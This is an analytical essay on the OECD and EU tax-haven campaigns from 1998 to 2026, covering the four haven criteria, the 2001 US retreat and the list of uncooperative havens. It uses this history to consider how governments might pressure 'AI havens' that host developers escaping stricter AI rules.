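# The OECD and EU campaigns against tax havens as a model for pressure on AI havens

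## How tax havens work and what an AI haven would be

A tax haven is a jurisdiction that foreigners use to escape tax at home because it has no tax, or only nominal tax, on the relevant income. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands are familiar examples, and economists often count larger places such as Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland. In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, began a campaign to make havens give up the secrecy and tax rules that cost other countries revenue. The G20, the United States and the European Union later joined the campaign, using blacklists, information-sharing treaties, prosecutions of banks and bulk exchange of account data.

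Some writers on AI policy expect a similar problem with AI. If a group of countries imposes strict rules on its AI developers, or agrees on common limits by treaty, a country outside the group can offer to host the work without those restrictions. The tax campaigns provide a long record of how outside pressure affects havens. But no government has yet run a campaign against an AI haven, so any lessons for AI have to be inferred from tax.

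### What foreigners use a tax haven for

The OECD's *Harmful Tax Competition* (1998), the report that opened the campaign, lists three purposes of tax havens. They hold passive investments, such as bonds that collect interest in a shell company, an arrangement the OECD calls "money boxes". They let companies book "paper" profits that were earned through work in another country. And they shield people's affairs, above all their bank accounts, from the tax authorities of other countries. They usually do this through bank secrecy laws, which stop banks from giving client information to tax authorities, especially foreign ones.

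The purposes of tax havens overlap, since a place to hold money is more useful if the tax authority at home can't see what is there. It helps to distinguish instead between two kinds of customer, people who hide income and multinationals that shift it to the haven on paper.

Suppose a surgeon lives in a country with a 40% tax on interest and keeps $1 million in a haven bank at 5%. The account earns $50,000 a year, on which the surgeon owes $20,000 at home. The surgeon commits personal tax evasion, which is illegal, by not declaring the interest, and bank secrecy keeps the tax authority from finding out. The bank charges $5,000 a year for the service, so the surgeon keeps $15,000 of the $20,000 that the home treasury loses each year.

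A multinational that earns $100 million a year in a country with a 25% tax on profits owes $25 million. Suppose it transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% rate and pays the subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. Only $20 million of profit remains at home, where the tax on it is $5 million, and the haven collects $4 million on the rest. The company's total tax bill falls to $9 million, although its laboratories, factories and customers have not moved. Moving a multinational's reported profits on paper to a low-tax jurisdiction in this way is called profit shifting. Much of it is legal, and where it is not, the dispute tends to be over whether the subsidiary charged a fair price, in this case $80 million for the use of the patents.

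A tax authority can tax the surgeon's account once it learns the account exists. It may have known about the patent royalty for years, because the company reported the royalty in its tax return, but no rule lets the authority tax the money. Exchanging bank data therefore helps a good deal against evasion but does little about profit shifting, for which governments need other tools, such as a minimum tax.

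In 1998 the OECD had only rough signs of how much money was at stake, and it conceded that the available data did not permit a detailed comparison. One sign was that direct investment by the G7 countries in low-tax Caribbean and South Pacific jurisdictions grew more than fivefold between 1985 and 1994, to over $200 billion. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) provides much better numbers, based on national statistics on the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms. Local firms in tax havens typically make 30 to 40 cents of pre-tax profit for each dollar of wages, while foreign firms in Ireland book $8. The paper treats most of that kind of gap as shifted profit and estimates that 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their home countries in 2015 ended up in havens.

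Tørsløv and his co-authors found that differences in capital intensity, such as foreign firms in Ireland owning more machinery per worker, explain at most a tenth of the excess. They got similar totals from a separate method based on suspiciously large cross-border payments for services and interest. For 2022, the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated shifted profits at $1 trillion and the resulting loss at almost 10% of corporate tax revenue worldwide, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*.

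### Who gains and who pays

In the patent example, the haven collects $4 million and the other country loses $20 million. If the haven has 50,000 inhabitants, it gains $80 a head from a law that costs almost nothing to pass. If the other country has 50 million, it loses 40 cents a head. The haven also gains registration fees and work for local lawyers, accountants and bankers. Fees can be a major source of revenue. Delaware, which plays a similar role in company registration within the United States, gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*.

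Tørsløv and colleagues find that haven governments, despite their low rates, raise more tax as a fraction of national income than countries with higher rates do. A large country cannot easily do the same, because the low rate would also apply to all the profits that its own firms already report at home. A small state has few such firms, so it gives up little revenue by setting a low rate.

The OECD concluded in 1998 that a country that pays for its public services without an income tax has no interest in stopping a "race to the bottom" in income tax, and so is unlikely to cooperate. Countries that depend on the tax could lose revenue, so they are more likely to agree on joint action. The OECD called the havens' customers "free riders" because they use their home country's schools and defence while others pay, and it applied the term to the havens' governments and residents as well.

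It is not obvious that hosting such customers wrongs anybody, though the vocabulary suggests it does. The OECD accepted that countries may choose high or low taxes, and that places with a poor location or few natural resources often see tax incentives as a way to compensate. It objected to rules tailored to attract savings and investment from elsewhere, or to help people avoid other countries' taxes. It noted that some called this "poaching" because the tax base "rightly" (the OECD's quotation marks) belongs to the other country.

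A country cannot fix this alone. It can tighten the rules for its own residents, but it cannot inspect a bank's records in another country. If it persuades one haven to reform, customers can move to another. The OECD worried about this displacement, and about business ending up somewhere even less transparent, so it wanted as many countries as possible in the discussion from the start.

### AI havens and compute havens

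Similarly, an AI haven is a jurisdiction that lets AI developers escape rules that bind them elsewhere. If it does this by hosting data centres, it is also a compute haven. "Compute" is the field's word for the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. An AI haven without data centres might instead offer a form of company that protects its owners from liability, or a copyright law that lets developers train models on books they could not lawfully copy at home.

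Compute gets most of the attention because it gives a government something physical to control. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped where the world's public cloud chips are, note that a state with AI data centres on its own soil probably has a better chance of making AI systems follow its rules than a state with none. The host can also choose not to impose any rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, warns that developers and cloud companies could relocate to places with lower standards or move only their workloads there. Moving workloads is much easier, because a developer can keep its offices and staff at home and rent the machines abroad.

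Argentina is the closest thing to a current candidate for an AI haven. "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," President Javier Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). Milei wants to cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries, a measure still before the Senate in early November. The terms do not require companies to keep any computing capacity for local use. Data centres also employ few people, so Argentina seems likely to gain few of the jobs that a haven usually expects in return for favourable terms.

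Argentina is not yet, or not clearly, an AI haven in the sense above. The definition depends on what developers escape by going there, and no treaty yet limits what they may train at home. So far Argentina offers cheap energy, space, low tax and a promise about the future. It is also a G20 member with more than 40 million people, quite unlike the usual picture of a haven as a tiny island living off fees. The OECD would not have objected to the tax cut in 1998, since its first report left out incentives for plant, buildings and equipment.

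The line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion will probably be as blurred for AI as it is for tax. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call conduct between the two "avoision" and classify the ways firms might use it to reduce their burden under the EU's AI Act.

### Nussbaum's comparison with offshore finance

Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst who teaches security studies at the University at Albany, wrote the fullest early version of the analogy. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) begins with how an oligarch might hide stolen money. A trust in Liechtenstein owns a shell company in Jersey. That company controls more shell companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a flat in Miami, so no single government sees the whole chain.

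Nussbaum then describes a hypothetical AI equivalent. A firm wants to use a text generator without safeguards to swing an election in a neighbouring country, which its own country forbids. So a holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and runs the system in a leased data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. In Nussbaum's view, AI resembles finance because both move at electronic speed, their assets are hard to find or seize across borders, and investigators need the cooperation of many governments, some of which compete for the business.

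Panama and Liberia register a disproportionate share of the world's large ships, whose owners use these "flags of convenience" to avoid costly safety, labour and tax rules. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can do this with something as big and trackable as a ship, software will be even harder to control. Nussbaum suggests the remedies governments use against money laundering: making large private firms check their customers, forming international task forces and relying on whistleblowers and journalists. Nussbaum warns that these measures "may not work very well".

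The comparison is weak evidence. It rests on resemblance, and its one real case of a company reacting to regulators is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, which was not offshoring. The comparison is also mainly with money laundering, where the customer needs to stay hidden. A large developer might train its models in a compute haven openly, just as the multinational holds its patents openly. The link in Nussbaum's chain that is easiest for a government to control is the data centre in Brazil, a building full of expensive equipment under one government's authority. The example does show that the parts of an AI business can be subject to different countries' laws, so a single country may be a haven for only one part.

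### Regulation, evasion and response

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), turn the same worry into a simple three-step model. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its own borders, where enforcement is easiest. Next, companies comply, leave the market or evade the rules by moving the activity to a jurisdiction with lighter ones, while still hoping to sell to customers in the original country. This kind of evasion can be legal, so it has more in common with profit shifting than with the surgeon's account. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

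Google Books illustrates the middle step. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and European readers could still use the service. Congress took the last step in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in European data centres, the Act required American companies to produce such data wherever they keep it.

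Depending on the costs, the game ends with no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving. Evasion is expensive for companies with large physical assets, because a government can seize the assets or stop goods at the border. Digital services are much cheaper to supply from abroad. Even so, Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to pursue them abroad.

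In the international version of the model, companies can share their gains with a host country, which gives it a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland, for example, drew technology firms with low taxes and light regulation, gained well-paid jobs and exports, and passed costs on to the rest of the EU. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. The possible global results are coexisting local regimes, harmonised rules, the worldwide spread of one large market's rules (the "Brussels effect"), or fragmentation. For AI, the three researchers expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation.

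Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also see a large country, the United States, as a candidate for a low-regulation host. In a summary of their work for the website ProMarket, they describe the US executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there.

The EU's AI Act already takes the third step, since it covers providers outside the EU whose systems affect the EU market. That gives a company that wants European customers less reason to flee to Patagonia. It does much less about a developer that trains a dangerous AI system abroad and sells nothing in Europe. A government would then have to put pressure on the host country, as the tax campaigns tried to do. The model offers little guidance on coercing a host, because its harmonisation comes mostly by consent.

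### The campaigns from 1998 to 2026

The dates and names below for the EU list's two revisions in 2026 come from Wahl (2026), in *Tax Blacklist*, and The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The OECD Council approves *Harmful Tax Competition*; Luxembourg and Switzerland abstain |
| June 2000 | The OECD names 35 tax havens |
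| May 2001 | US Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill withdraws support for much of the project |
| February 2009 | The Swiss bank UBS settles a US criminal case over hidden accounts |
| April 2009 | G20 leaders threaten sanctions against havens; the OECD publishes a grey list |
| March 2010 | The United States enacts FATCA, which makes foreign banks report American clients |
| July 2014 | The OECD issues the Common Reporting Standard for automatic exchange of account data |
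| September 2017 | The first countries exchange data under the standard |
| December 2017 | The EU adopts its first list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions |
| 2021 | More than 130 countries agree on a minimum tax for multinationals |
| 2024 | The minimum tax takes effect in the first countries |
| February 2026 | The EU adds Vietnam and the Turks and Caicos Islands and removes three others, leaving ten |
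| October 2026 | The EU removes Panama and Vietnam, leaving eight |

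## The OECD's 1998 criteria and its list of 35 tax havens

The OECD had to decide what counted as a tax haven before it could publish a list, and the term had no precise technical meaning. In 1987 it had settled for a reputation test, under which a place was probably a tax haven if it offered itself as one or was generally recognised as one. *Harmful Tax Competition* kept reputation as a factor but added others that an official could check.

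The OECD first divided low-tax countries into three groups. The first had little or no income tax. The second had an ordinary income tax but exempted certain income under a special regime. The third had lower rates than other countries, and the OECD left this group alone and said it was not proposing a minimum rate. It wrote one test for tax havens and another for the special regimes.

### The four tax haven factors

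To identify a tax haven, the OECD looked for four things:

- no tax, or only nominal tax, on the relevant income
- no effective exchange of information with other governments about the people and companies that benefit
- a lack of transparency in the jurisdiction's laws or in how officials apply them
- no requirement that companies carry on substantial activity there

Some havens had treaties to help foreign prosecutors with drug cases or criminal tax fraud, but the OECD did not think that was enough, because they still kept bank information from tax authorities in ordinary civil cases. Transparency meant that taxpayers could find out the rules and hold officials to them, and that foreign tax authorities could learn how the rules applied to a particular taxpayer. A private deal over a company's tax bill would meet neither requirement. The substantial activity criterion was aimed at "booking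 centres", where companies record transactions without adding any value. The OECD admitted that substance is hard to judge, since managing a fund may take real work while a paper company takes none.

The absence of tax was the only necessary criterion in the OECD's 1998 report. It "may be sufficient" when combined with a reputation as a place where non-residents escape tax at home, and would "typically" identify a haven when combined with serious limits on information. A jurisdiction with no income tax could therefore publish all its rules, answer every foreign request and still count as a haven because of its reputation. The OECD was more cautious when it applied the test. *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), the report that contained the list, stated that zero tax was not sufficient and that the result depended on all the circumstances, including the size of the untaxed offshore sector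 relative to the rest of the economy. Neither report gave weights or thresholds.

Making zero tax a necessary condition also excluded some important places. Someone with a hidden account can use a Swiss bank just as well as one in the Bahamas. But Switzerland taxes income, so it could not count as a tax haven under this test, however secretive its banks were. The Tax Justice Network, in *Identifying Tax Havens* (2007), blames the judgements about reputation for a list "made up essentially of small jurisdictions", but the income tax condition probably mattered at least as much.

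### Vanuatu under the four factors

Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, was on the June 2000 list. Shortly before the list came out, the economist Terry Dwyer, then at the Australian National University, wrote that Vanuatu had no income tax, capital gains tax, withholding tax or death duties. It therefore clearly met the first of the OECD's factors, no or only nominal taxes. Dwyer called it a "natural tax haven" because a country with a lot of subsistence farming can rely on indirect taxes and resource rents.

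Vanuatu also offered itself to foreigners. In 1970, when Britain and France jointly governed the islands, British officials introduced offshore banking by regulation. Later laws provided for trust companies, insurers and exempt companies, and Vanuatu kept the policy after independence in 1980. On the strictest reading of the 1998 report, the OECD needed no further evidence to call Vanuatu a tax haven.

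Dwyer points out that a country without these taxes doesn't need tax treaties. But countries commonly exchange information through such treaties, so Vanuatu did poorly on that factor too. The exempt companies count against it on substance, since such a company typically does its business outside the country where it is registered. Transparency is harder to judge, because there is no rate to negotiate in secret if everybody pays zero. The answer would depend on supervision and disclosure, such as whether anyone had to record who owned a company.

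Dwyer thought the whole exercise was misconceived, and questioned why a country that doesn't tax should be blamed when business moves there from one that does. Dwyer also argued that a test based on intent would clear Hong Kong, whose low taxes are domestic policy, and condemn Singapore, which has higher taxes but special incentives for international business. This is a fair objection to treating zero tax as suspicious in itself, but it has less force against the 1970 regulation, which was designed to attract foreign money. The regulation also makes it awkward for Britain to accuse Vanuatu, and Dwyer suggested that Vanuatu remind the former colonial powers of its financial sector's "parentage".

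### A different test for member countries

For countries with an ordinary income tax, the OECD judged individual regimes instead of the whole country. It considered a preferential regime harmful if it taxed the relevant income at a low or zero effective rate and had at least one other bad feature. Secrecy and poor transparency were again among these features. The new key factor was "ring-fencing", which means keeping a regime separate from the country's own economy. A government can do this by excluding its own residents from the regime, or by barring the companies that use it from the domestic market or from dealing in the domestic currency.

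Suppose a country taxes its own insurers at 30% but taxes foreign-owned insurers at 2%, on condition that they sell no policies locally. It still collects as much from its own insurers as before, so other countries bear nearly all the loss of revenue. The OECD treated this separation, called ring-fencing, as strong evidence of harm, since a government that protects its own economy from its own tax law presumably knows the law is harmful. By the same logic, a country would be ring-fencing its AI rules if it let foreign developers train models that its own firms were forbidden to train.

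The OECD added eight lesser factors, such as a negotiable tax rate. It then asked three economic questions that were not part of its test for havens: whether the regime created new activity or only moved it from elsewhere, whether the country had enough activity to match the income booked there, and whether tax was the main reason for locating the activity there.

The OECD gave its members guidelines but put havens on a list because it expected only countries that relied on income tax to cooperate willingly. A less principled reason is probably that the report needed the members' approval but not the havens'. Under the guidelines, which were not binding, members would add no harmful regimes, report existing ones within two years and remove their harmful features by April 2003. Companies already using a regime could keep its benefits until the end of 2005. For havens, the OECD emphasized "defensive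 measures", its name for penalties on dealings with them.

In June 2000 the OECD named 47 potentially harmful regimes in member countries, including Ireland's financial services centre and several Dutch tax rulings. It put off a decision on holding companies in 13 members. The OECD (2004) later reported that members had abolished or begun to phase out 18 of the 47 regimes and had amended 14. It judged another 13 harmless and left two unresolved, one in Switzerland and one in Luxembourg. The 13 regimes judged harmless included Australian and Canadian banking regimes that had raised concerns about ring-fencing. The OECD excused them because they were small and both countries had very high standards of information exchange.

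So members changed about two-thirds of the regimes without facing any joint sanction. The OECD was not solely responsible for these changes, because EU governments had separately promised in December 1997 to roll back harmful business tax regimes.

### Why Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained

Luxembourg and Switzerland attached statements to the 1998 report. Luxembourg suspected that the report's purpose was "to abolish bank secrecy" more than to stop harmful tax competition, and it objected to the use of reputation as a criterion because it had no objective basis. Switzerland complained that the OECD was protecting high-tax countries by treating low rates as a sign of harm.

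Both countries favored a withholding tax as an alternative to exchanging information. The bank deducts the tax from interest before paying it out, so the customer's government knows that the customer has paid some tax, but the bank does not disclose the customer's name. Switzerland said its own rate was the highest in the OECD and that the system cost less to run than exchanging information. Both countries also disliked that the report focused on finance and other mobile services and left out industry.

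Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained when the OECD approved its 1998 report, and both declared that it did not bind them. Switzerland had seriously considered a veto but abstained so that the other members could go ahead. The abstentions left two of the world's main banking centres outside a campaign against bank secrecy, which the havens later emphasized. Switzerland also predicted that a "selective and repressive approach" would give havens no reason to join in and might make offshore centres more attractive.

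### From 47 candidates to 35 names

The OECD gave the job of listing havens to a new body of member governments, the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices. The OECD describes the procedure in its 2000 report. The Forum used published sources to identify 47 jurisdictions that might meet the criteria. It asked each of them for information, and small study groups wrote factual reports. In many cases the jurisdiction agreed with the facts in its report. The Forum made its evaluations in November 1999, and the OECD Council endorsed them on 16 June 2000.

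Six of the 47 jurisdictions did not meet the criteria. Six more (Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino) made "advance commitments" before publication. Each promised publicly, at the highest political level, to end its harmful practices by the end of 2005, to add no new ones in the meantime and to agree a timetable with the Forum. In return, the OECD left them off the list even if they still met the criteria.

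That left 35 jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Jersey, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Panama and Nauru. Thirteen had constitutional ties to an OECD member, eight of them to Britain and one, the US Virgin Islands, to the United States.

Because of the advance commitments, the list is a poor guide to where the money was. *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan, 2007) notes that the Cayman Islands never appeared on it, although the value of its bank accounts had tripled since the project began. The OECD also later decided that Barbados, the Maldives and Tonga should not have been listed. The EU has since written its own criteria, and *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025) still describes the choice of criteria as a key policy challenge.

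Being one of the 35 carried no penalty at first. The OECD asked members not to base new sanctions on the June list and promised a second one, the List of Uncooperative Tax Havens, by 31 July 2001. A jurisdiction would go on this second list automatically unless it sent the OECD's Secretary-General a letter with much the same promises as the advance commitments. The OECD (2000) announced the first two such promises in December, from the Isle of Man and the Netherlands Antilles.

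### The threatened measures

The OECD listed eleven possible defensive measures against uncooperative havens. Several would raise the tax on dealings with them. A government could refuse to let companies deduct payments to a haven, deny them credit for tax paid there, or impose a withholding tax on payments to it. Others would make the dealings easier to see, through more audits and compulsory reporting with heavy penalties. A government could also end its tax treaties with the haven. Separately, the OECD invited governments to take a haven's listing into account when giving non-essential aid.

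Refusing a deduction can be a severe penalty. In the earlier patent example, paying royalties to a haven subsidiary cut the company's total tax from $25 million to $9 million. If its home country disallowed the deduction for those royalties, the company would owe the full $25 million at home and $4 million to the haven, which is $4 million more than if it had not used the haven.

A country that imposed these measures alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage, so the OECD wanted members to act together, but they never did. Hishikawa records in *The Death of Tax Havens?* that the OECD moved the deadline for commitments to February 2002 and postponed the measures to April 2003. The original deadline passed "without a murmur", in Sullivan's words, and the OECD later admitted that it did not intend to pursue the measures. In 2004 the OECD still had only a procedure by which a member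 could propose joint action and the others could decline. Five jurisdictions were then still on the uncooperative list: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, Monaco and the Marshall Islands.

Individual countries had their own measures, some older than the list. By 1998, Spain refused deductions for services bought in tax havens unless the taxpayer could prove that the transaction had taken place.

The threat may still have had some effect, since 27 of the 35 tax havens had made commitments by the end of 2003. But most did so after the OECD narrowed its demands in 2001, so their commitments are weak evidence of what the original threat could have achieved.

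### The havens' objection and the OECD's reply

The listed jurisdictions complained that they had no part in writing the rules. The Commonwealth Secretariat, which serves an association of mostly former British territories, calls this a "democratic deficit". It argues that the OECD gave the small states it selected no meaningful input into the listing process. It also points out that the list had more names than the OECD had members (29 at the time).

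The OECD replied that it had "invited and encouraged" each jurisdiction's full participation in the review. That seems true of the review, but the criteria were already settled by then, so a haven could only correct the facts about itself. While drafting the 1998 report, the OECD had held seminars for non-members in Mexico, Istanbul and Singapore. It named 29 participants, none of them among the 35 listed havens or the six that made advance commitments. It offered tax havens a dialogue only if they first clearly signalled that they wished to curtail their harmful practices.

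Jeffrey Owens, who led the OECD's tax work, gave a blunter defence, quoted by the Commonwealth Secretariat. He said members had concluded that they needed deadlines, and a distinction between cooperative and uncooperative jurisdictions, to get havens "to come to the table". His explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the havens were already taking part, but it is a more convincing account of why the OECD used threats.

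The OECD left tax rates to each country, but it told havens what information to share and how to treat foreign companies. In *Sovereignty, Taxation and Social Contract* (2009), the legal scholar Allison Christians asks why principles framed by a small and elite group should limit the taxing rights of sovereign nations. Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, wants the UN to set the rules. William Wechsler, a former senior US official, explained in 2002 that Washington had avoided the UN in its own campaign against under-regulated financial centres because in the General Assembly the countries with weak rules would easily have outvoted those that wanted strong ones.

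## The United States withdraws support in 2001

The OECD could threaten havens with penalties, but only its members could impose them, and no member had more influence than the United States. Until 2001 the US government strongly supported the campaign. For two years it co-chaired the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices, which drew up the list of havens. In the US Treasury's *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*, Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called the identification of havens "a crucial step". In its last budget the Clinton administration asked Congress to require reporting of payments to havens and to deny tax credits for income earned through them, both measures very similar to those the OECD was threatening. Congress had passed neither when George W. Bush became president in January 2001.

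### The lobbying and O'Neill's statement

Bush's Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, did not oppose the project at first. After a G7 meeting in February, he said that parts of it were under review but that he supported its emphasis on transparency and the exchange of tax information.

Opponents were already organising. Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican congressional staffer, ran the new Center for Freedom and Prosperity and worked closely with Daniel Mitchell, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Sullivan credits the two with prompting many letters to the Treasury from anti-tax members of Congress. The Congressional Black Caucus also wrote, but because it feared for the "fragile economies" of America's Caribbean neighbours. FreedomWorks' *The Tax Fight Goes Global* accused high-tax governments of wanting an "international tax cartel" and urged O'Neill to disengage.

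O'Neill published his answer in the Washington Times on 10 May 2001. He was troubled by the premise "that low tax rates are somehow suspect" and by the idea that any group of countries should interfere in another country's tax system. He called the project "too broad" in its current form. But he wrote that the United States needed information from havens to prosecute tax evaders, and he asked the OECD to concentrate on that.

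Most newspapers reported only the first half. The United States had not left the project, despite The Irish Times' headline *US pulls out of OECD tax controls*. It kept its seat on the Forum's four-member steering group and spent the next few months negotiating a smaller version of it. The European Commission said it "very much regretted" the US decision. It was worried because EU governments had agreed to exchange information on savings accounts only if countries such as Switzerland and the United States made similar arrangements. The OECD said it would carry on, as Accountancy Age reported in *OECD pledges to continue with crackdown*.

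### The Senate hearing of July 2001

Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called O'Neill to a hearing on 18 July. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the transcript as *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001).

Levin presented a chart showing that the 35 listed havens had registered about 1.1 million offshore companies, yet fewer than 6,000 American taxpayers had reported an account in any of them. Donald Alexander, a former head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who supported Levin's effort, pointed out two weaknesses in this evidence. It compared companies with accounts, and taxpayers generally ignored the question about foreign accounts on their returns. Levin's evidence from Antigua is better because both figures concern Americans with accounts. Only 87 Americans had reported accounts there, while the owner of a single Antiguan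 bank estimated that half of its 8,000 clients came from the United States.

O'Neill agreed that evasion was serious but kept asking why everybody cited the same case, a Cayman bank whose former owner had testified that nearly all his clients were American tax evaders. Levin replied that this was the only banker who had confessed. O'Neill's own written testimony supports Levin's reply. In it, O'Neill explained that the IRS could prove the evasion only because the banker cooperated.

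Levin's strongest point was a comparison with money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against laundering, had published its own blacklist in June 2000, the same month as the OECD. Four listed countries had since improved their laws enough to be removed, and the Treasury publicly supported sanctions against those that refused to reform. On tax, however, O'Neill wrote in *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs* that lists and defensive measures "ultimately will not help". He wanted to reserve joint penalties for havens acting in bad faith. When Levin pressed him, he said he would support sanctions in the end, provided they "really do something".

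O'Neill then offered a deal, "without consultation with my staff", to have treaties within a year with havens that hosted more than half of all offshore companies. He had come close by July 2002, when the United States had signed information agreements with the British Virgin Islands, the Bahamas and Antigua, which together had about 42% of the companies on Levin's chart, and with the Cayman Islands, which were not on it. Panama, with another 370,000 companies, did not sign until 2010.

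### Tax competition and secrecy

O'Neill's case for tax competition treats governments like businesses. If one taxes heavily and spends badly, investors can move to a country that does better, and the risk of losing them makes governments more careful with money. Governments that agree not to undercut each other remove that pressure, much as companies do when they fix prices.

Salinas (2003), in *The OECD Tax Competition Initiative*, adds the sovereignty argument that each nation is best placed to decide how to tax. The Cayman Islands had never taxed income, so Salinas doubts that they chose a zero rate to lure foreigners. Many havens also have little else to sell. In Barbados, a third of government revenue came from financial services.

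The OECD accepted much of this argument. Its 2001 progress report credits competition with lower tax rates, broader tax bases and more efficient public spending. Rich countries were not innocent either. O'Neill reminded the senators that the United States does not tax foreigners on the interest they earn there and, without a treaty, probably does not tell their governments about it. He also said Italy's finance minister thought Italy would have qualified as a tax haven under the original project. That must be an exaggeration, since Italy had an ordinary income tax.

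The reply is that bank secrecy isn't a form of tax competition. The surgeon in the earlier example owes tax at home on interest from foreign accounts, so a haven's zero rate saves the surgeon money only if the bank keeps the account secret. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "lawful tax shelters do not need to be kept secret." Levin observed that the OECD had taken the Cayman Islands off its list of candidates while they still had no income tax, which makes it hard to believe that the OECD's real aim was to raise their rates.

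The Center for Freedom and Prosperity rejected this reply. It opposed exchanging tax information even in specific cases, partly for privacy reasons. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House, called the proposals "assaults on financial privacy". Sheldon Cohen, another former IRS commissioner, answered that American banks had long reported their customers' interest to the IRS, which is legally required to keep it confidential. He recalled that when the IRS introduced computers in the 1960s, reported dividends rose 26% in a year. O'Neill sided with the former commissioners on exchanging information, so the lobbyists won only half of what they wanted.

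However, the reply does not cover multinationals that moved their patents to a haven, because only the low tax rate attracted them. Havens that draw these companies are engaging in tax competition, but only for profits on paper. The OECD's requirement of substantial activity was the test for havens that most directly targeted such profits, and O'Neill wanted to drop it.

An agreement to share information would also do little about a developer that openly trained a forbidden system in a compute haven, unless other governments could make the developer stop.

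### What the OECD changed in November 2001

The OECD published the new terms in its progress report of November 2001.

| | Terms of June 2000 | Terms of November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| What a haven had to promise | Transparency, exchange of information and an end to practices that fail the substantial-activity test | Transparency and exchange of information |
| Deadline for the promise | 31 July 2001 | 28 February 2002 |
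| Earliest joint penalties | After 31 July 2001 | No earlier than for OECD members with harmful regimes |
| Time to write a plan for carrying it out | 6 months | 12 months |
| Deadline for the reforms | End of 2005 | End of 2005 |

The OECD changed its test for an *uncooperative* tax haven but kept its definition of a tax haven, which still included all four factors. If Vanuatu agreed to share information, it could keep its exempt companies and zero tax without risking penalties, even though it would still meet the OECD's definition of a tax haven.

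Substantial activity proved as hard to judge as the OECD had expected in 1998. The Forum tried to avoid this problem by asking whether a haven discouraged local business, which in practice meant looking for ring-fencing, or tax breaks reserved for foreigners. O'Neill objected that this test could catch only havens with an income tax. A country that taxes nobody has no special rate to offer foreigners, so the test would have missed the most extreme havens.

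The remaining demands were substantial. A haven had to let its officials obtain bank records and the names of companies' real owners, and share them with other governments in both civil and criminal tax cases. It could not refuse a request on the grounds that the conduct was legal under its own law or that it had no use for the information itself. It also had to end secret tax rulings.

O'Neill said that the United States had argued for each change but had not been alone, and the OECD's account also mentions complaints from other members and from the havens. Some of these complaints came before O'Neill's statement, as the havens had put their case to the OECD at a conference in Barbados in January.

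The new terms made secrecy almost the only target, and not every member liked them. Belgium and Portugal abstained. Luxembourg had complained in 1998 that the project was really an attack on bank secrecy, and it now regretted that the OECD had moved further from fighting harmful competition over "the location of economic activities".

### The list of seven

When the progress report came out, only five of the 35 listed havens had made commitments. By April 2002, when the OECD finally published its List of Uncooperative Tax Havens, 25 had done so and the OECD had dropped three others as wrongly listed. That left seven: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu.

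Twenty havens signed up within about five months after the OECD narrowed its demand. The narrower demand is the most likely reason so many havens committed after holding out for more than a year. The later deadline and the attacks of September 2001, which made financial secrecy harder to defend, may also have contributed.

The seven came off the list slowly. Vanuatu and Nauru made commitments in 2003, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands in 2007. Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco held out until early 2009, when the G20 was threatening sanctions, and the OECD removed them that May. The OECD never imposed joint penalties on any of the seven, and it removed each one for making a commitment, without waiting for it to be carried out.

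### Did the campaign fail?

In *Havens in a Storm* (2006), which Sullivan reviews at length, the political scientist J.C. Sharman argues that the small states had prevailed by 2002, and that they did so by argument. The OECD depended on its reputation as an impartial expert body, and the havens damaged that reputation by portraying it as a rich countries' club that bullied outsiders and excused Switzerland and Luxembourg. Sharman says the Center for Freedom and Prosperity played a pivotal part in changing the Bush administration's mind. He also thinks the later commitments were nearly worthless, because many havens made them conditional on what their competitors did.

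Sullivan agrees that the OECD fell short but is kinder to O'Neill. He thinks that the project lacked focus, that information exchange was the right priority, and that losing the substantial-activity test was "no big deal". He blames the damage on the conditions attached to the promises. The tax scholar Alex Easson took nearly the opposite view in 2004, arguing that the United States had "hijacked" a project about mobile business and turned it towards its own concerns about money laundering, terrorism and evasion by individuals.

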